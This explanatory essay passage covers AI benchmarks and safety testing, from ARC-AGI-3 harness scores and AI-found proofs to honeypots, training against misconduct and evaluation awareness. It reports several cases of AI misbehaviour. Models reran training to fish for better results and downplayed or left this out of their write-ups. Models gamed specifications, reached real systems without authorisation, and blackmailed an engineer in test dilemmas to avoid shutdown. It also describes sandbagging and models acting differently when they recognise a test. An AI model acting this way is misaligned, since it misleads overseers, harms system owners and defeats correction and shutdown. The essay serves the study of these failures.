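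In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward notes the model selects, while the "provider adapter" also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% in November. It did so with the adapter. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, below Claude Fable 5.2's 79%.

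*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the harness too much credit for the September result. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3% with much the same settings. A harness that discards a model's reasoning handicaps the model, and removing that handicap helps only if the model was already reasoning well.

Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation. On the standard harness, its scores rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, but with the adapter they were at least 98.4% at every level in that range. Without the adapter, the model probably had to rediscover what it had already worked out.

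*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) counts any change in the description, images or actions an agent receives as a different environment, and keeps them fixed when it compares agents. The same rule makes sense for harnesses. The standard harness is fairer for ranking models from different companies, but the adapter is a better guide for a customer whose software also preserves the model's reasoning.

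### Practice on similar games

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra practised on games like these. Developers have had the public games since March and could have generated many more. The foundation now advises benchmark designers to make private tests different in kind from the public examples, because a private test with new items of the same kind no longer detects such practice.

If Astra did practise, its score still shows that it can learn an unseen game of this family about as efficiently as a person. But the score would be weaker evidence that Astra learns efficiently in general, because Chollet's measure is meant to discount skill that comes from practice.

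An agent can do much of its learning during the game. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an openly available Qwen model on a single graphics card without internet access. The agents tested their guesses about a game's rules with short series of actions, and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable scripts. The best submission scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Frieder attributes this result to many separate design and training choices. However, one selected submission did use a model further trained by reinforcement learning.

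### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't recall the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best limit of 240.

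This is the strongest evidence so far that models can go beyond their training data. They couldn't have memorised the answer, because nobody had found it, and a computer checked the proof, so lenient grading can't explain the result. Individual steps may well use techniques from published papers, as most human proofs do, but combining them to prove something mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years is still generalisation.

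Open problems are less useful for estimating how often a model will succeed. Sharma and Chopra cite a test of a Gemini-based agent on 700 conjectures that a database listed as open. It dealt with 13, or under 2%, and for eight of those it had found a solution that somebody had already published. So an obscure problem may be listed as open only because the keeper of the list hadn't seen the solution. This wouldn't happen with a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, but people who announce famous proofs seldom report how many other problems the model tried without success. A failure also reveals little about the model, because everybody else may have failed too.

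### A training method the models had not seen

Another test of novelty uses a discovery that people have made but the model hasn't seen. In October 2026 Epoch AI published the first results of one such test, InnovationEval (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a better way to train a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a method that researchers had published in January, too late to be in either model's training data.

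*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced that method. When a model fails at a task, the same model is given its attempt again along with feedback, such as an error message. The feedback changes the probabilities the model assigns to the words in the attempt, and training moves the probabilities it assigns without feedback towards these new ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved at most 35% of the published method's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, and excluding the gain from rerunning experiments, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them.

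By the time Epoch AI published, newer models had probably trained on the January paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method from memory, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up. Neither matched the original result, so besides lacking ideas, the models had trouble making a known one work.

### Why a model can succeed at one and fail at the other

The models in Epoch AI's test were older than the one behind the Riemann proof, but this can't be the whole explanation, because one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved an open problem in mathematics. The two kinds of task differ in how easily a model can check its work, how much it can search and how much help it gets.

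Suppose a single attempt at a proof succeeds one time in 1,000. Over 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%,

and a proof checker will identify it. Now suppose that attempts at a new training method succeed equally often, but that random variation makes 5% of the failures look like successes. Among 5,000 attempts there would be about five real successes and 250 false ones, so a promising result would be genuine only about 2% of the time. Running each experiment again would help to separate them, but every repeat uses up computing time. With 3,000 hours, an agent could not come close to 5,000 full training runs in the first place.

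Proof checkers also let a model correct itself. If Lean rejects a step, the model can try another straight away, whereas a disappointing training run could result from a bad idea, a mistake in the code or bad luck. The ARC Prize Foundation's report suggests that current models can automate work in fields where they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers. Mathematics in Lean meets both conditions, but inventing a training method meets only the first, because its feedback is slow and noisy.

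Human guidance matters too. According to Alpöge, Claude pulled far ahead near the end of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge had guided the approach until then. Epoch AI's agents worked by themselves, so they had to choose a direction, notice when it was failing and decide what to try next.

Other research tasks fit this pattern. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* gave models a much better defined goal, to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. According to the title, Fable 5 is state of the art both at the task and at exploiting loopholes in the instructions. Prime Intellect likewise gave research agents a measurable target and no internet access. The agents made progress, but none produced a fundamentally new method, and models differed widely in how well they interpreted noisy results.

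Epoch AI's result covers only one method and two models, and the comparison is with a published success. Most human attempts to invent a training method probably achieve less than that one did, so a fairer comparison would give human researchers the same task, the same computing time and no access to the paper. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat the test, but each round will need a different discovery because later models' training data will include text about the last one.

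## Tests of how safely a model behaves

A model that deletes a customer database halfway through an ordinary job can do far more damage than one that wastes computing time on a failed attempt at a new training method. People who deploy models therefore want to know how a model tends to behave, as well as what it can do. Researchers call the first a propensity and the second a capability. One success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but a model that behaves well in every test could still misbehave later.

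A single serious failure may barely lower an average score. A model that behaves perfectly in 999 of 1,000 scenarios but deletes a database in the other still averages 99.9 out of 100.

Some serious failures happen when nobody is scoring a model's conduct. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both the company's own operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A score that counted only the security problems a model solved would not have recorded this behaviour.

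### What a clean record allows

If a model misbehaves in a share p of cases and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a model completes n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 such trials, the limit is only about 0.3%, which would allow up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

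Trials in a conduct test are often far from independent. If testers run ten scenarios 100 times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, they have ten independent trials instead of 1,000. For ten trials, the exact formula gives a limit of about 26%.

The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose 1% of real uses involve a situation that the test leaves out, such as an agent reading in a company's email that it plans to replace the agent. The 1,000 clean trials provide no direct evidence about those uses. The model could fail in all of them, so the overall limit rises from 0.3% to about 1.3%, or 13,000 failures in a million uses.

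Testers can look for rare failures more efficiently with honeypots, scenarios they design to tempt a model into misbehaving. But the failure rate in use also depends on how often similar situations arise, which developers seldom know. If a model misbehaves in 20% of honeypots, and real situations like them arise once in 100,000 uses, it will misbehave about twice in a million uses. If they arise once in 1,000 uses, it will do so about 200 times.

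### What the public benchmarks cover

The most widely used benchmarks contain few scenarios of this kind. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match each of the 194,955 questions mentioned earlier to a list of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities in the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. Most of the relevant questions concerned hallucination or unreliable performance, leaving about 7% on average for the other 20 categories. None concerned self-replication, evading human oversight or automated AI research.

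These figures describe only six benchmarks, which Prandi and colleagues chose mostly from those that leading developers report. The knowledge test MMLU and the bias test BBQ supplied 89% of the questions. A multiple-choice exam is unlikely to measure whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The study is good evidence that a company can't meet the Act's requirements by quoting its usual benchmark scores, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for the missing risks, because it did not count the honeypots and other special tests that developers also run.

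Benchmarks labelled as safety tests may measure something else. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks largely followed their general ability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such scores as progress in safety. Similarly, in 2026 Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ correlated more with reasoning than with other measures of bias, a failure of discriminant validity.

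A tester can allow for this, as with effective robustness, by comparing a model's safety score with the score predicted from its general ability. Suppose that across many models the predicted safety score is 40 plus half the ability score. An old model scores 80 on both ability and safety, exactly as predicted. Its successor scores 90 on ability and 86 on safety. The developer could announce a six-point gain in safety, but five of those points would be expected from the gain in ability alone.

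Those five points may still be worth having. A model that knows more about medicines, and so gives fewer false answers about them, is safer for the people who ask. The score is misleading mainly when people take it as evidence that safety work succeeded, or that a model is safe in ways unrelated to knowledge. Greater ability increases some risks, since a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves.

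### Training on the test and training on the reasons

Anthropic has studied whether good conduct on a test carries over to other situations. Earlier research had put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, in which some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. Its main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypots, test scenarios in which a model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. It also used a separate automated audit to cover a wider range of misconduct.

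The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant always resisted temptation in scenarios built like the honeypots, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values, and deleted those instructions before training. This lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

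Results on the audit did not improve as much. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much overall. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released Anthropic model that had been trained on scenarios like these, showed a similar pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

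The best alternative was a set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant has no decision of its own to make and no tools to misuse. Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots as much as 85 million tokens of honeypot training had, and the resulting model did best on the audit's overall measure of misconduct. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

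Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. On the blackmail test, a large set of these documents and stories cut the rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs.

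The advice was closely related in theme to the honeypot test, though its format was different. The researchers generated it starting from a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance one's own interests. They also compared many versions of their data on the honeypots, so the audit is better evidence of generalisation than the honeypot scores are. The audit is also a finite test, however. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots, which Kutasov and colleagues say does not guarantee safety in every situation.

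OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result with stories. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, another on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models ranked as expected. On tests in which they acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly, and on some tests the model trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on good examples.

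The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Anthropic's largest set of documents was about as large. But OpenAI's documents covered a narrow range of scenarios, while Anthropic's explained a whole set of principles, and Anthropic's models also had some training in good conduct. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical training in conduct can adopt different values, depending on which documents they trained on first.

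Training towards a benchmark sometimes improves behaviour beyond that benchmark. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that improve scores on public safety benchmarks. For ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, the best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. This may be because the agents worked on several benchmarks for each failure, including three for privacy violations (Anthropic, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, 2026), and a narrow fix is less likely to satisfy several different tests than one. Researchers also already knew how to measure these failures.

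Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### When a model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It creates a distribution shift that testers can't remove by adding more scenarios, because every scenario they add is also a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real uses for tests. It misbehaves in 0.1% of the cases it takes for tests and in 2% of the rest. Its failure rates are then

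in testing: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%
in use: 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 2% = 1.81%.

The test would understate the problem by a factor of six. A test could also overstate the problem, since a model may behave worse in an obvious simulation, where its actions have no consequences. A model could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, and Bengio and colleagues warn that such abilities could go undetected before a model's release.

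*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about where each came from. The models' AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Among the models in the study from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best. A 2025 study found AUCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, but it used different transcripts.

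These models are partly recognising writing style. In a side experiment, every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. The models were also answering a direct question about the transcripts, and a model that can answer correctly when asked may not consider the matter during a task.

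Developers therefore also count how often models mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. According to *EvalDetectBench*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report published with the model) reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. These counts are a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They may also be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

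Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) showed that a simple formula applied to a model's internal values could separate test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such a distinction in all six open models studied. For *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal state in words and another to reconstruct that state from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had identified a test without saying so. The training does not force the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

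### Whether recognising a test changes conduct

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would otherwise. If the model in the example misbehaved in 2% of cases whether or not it took them for tests, both rates would be 2%, and its evaluation awareness would not distort the result. A high recognition score alone is therefore no reason to discard a safety result.

Testers can check this by weakening the internal signal that marks a situation as a test and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Several research groups, including Anthropic's, have found that this changed safety-relevant behaviour, so the driver comparison fails at least in part for those models. Adjusting a model's internal values can also have other effects, so testers need to compare the result with that of an unrelated adjustment of the same size. If misconduct rose from 1% to 1.2%, the original result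 would need a small correction, but a rise to 20% would make it almost useless.

Safety tests can also use real conversations. In one test, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which models tended to deceive the user, with identifying details removed, and had the new model write the next reply. A second model then looked for deception in the new model's reasoning. The research round-up *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june* reports that replaying real conversations and simulating deployment measure misbehaviour more accurately. Ordinary conversations contain few severe temptations, though, so replaying them can miss the rare cases that matter, as any random sample can.
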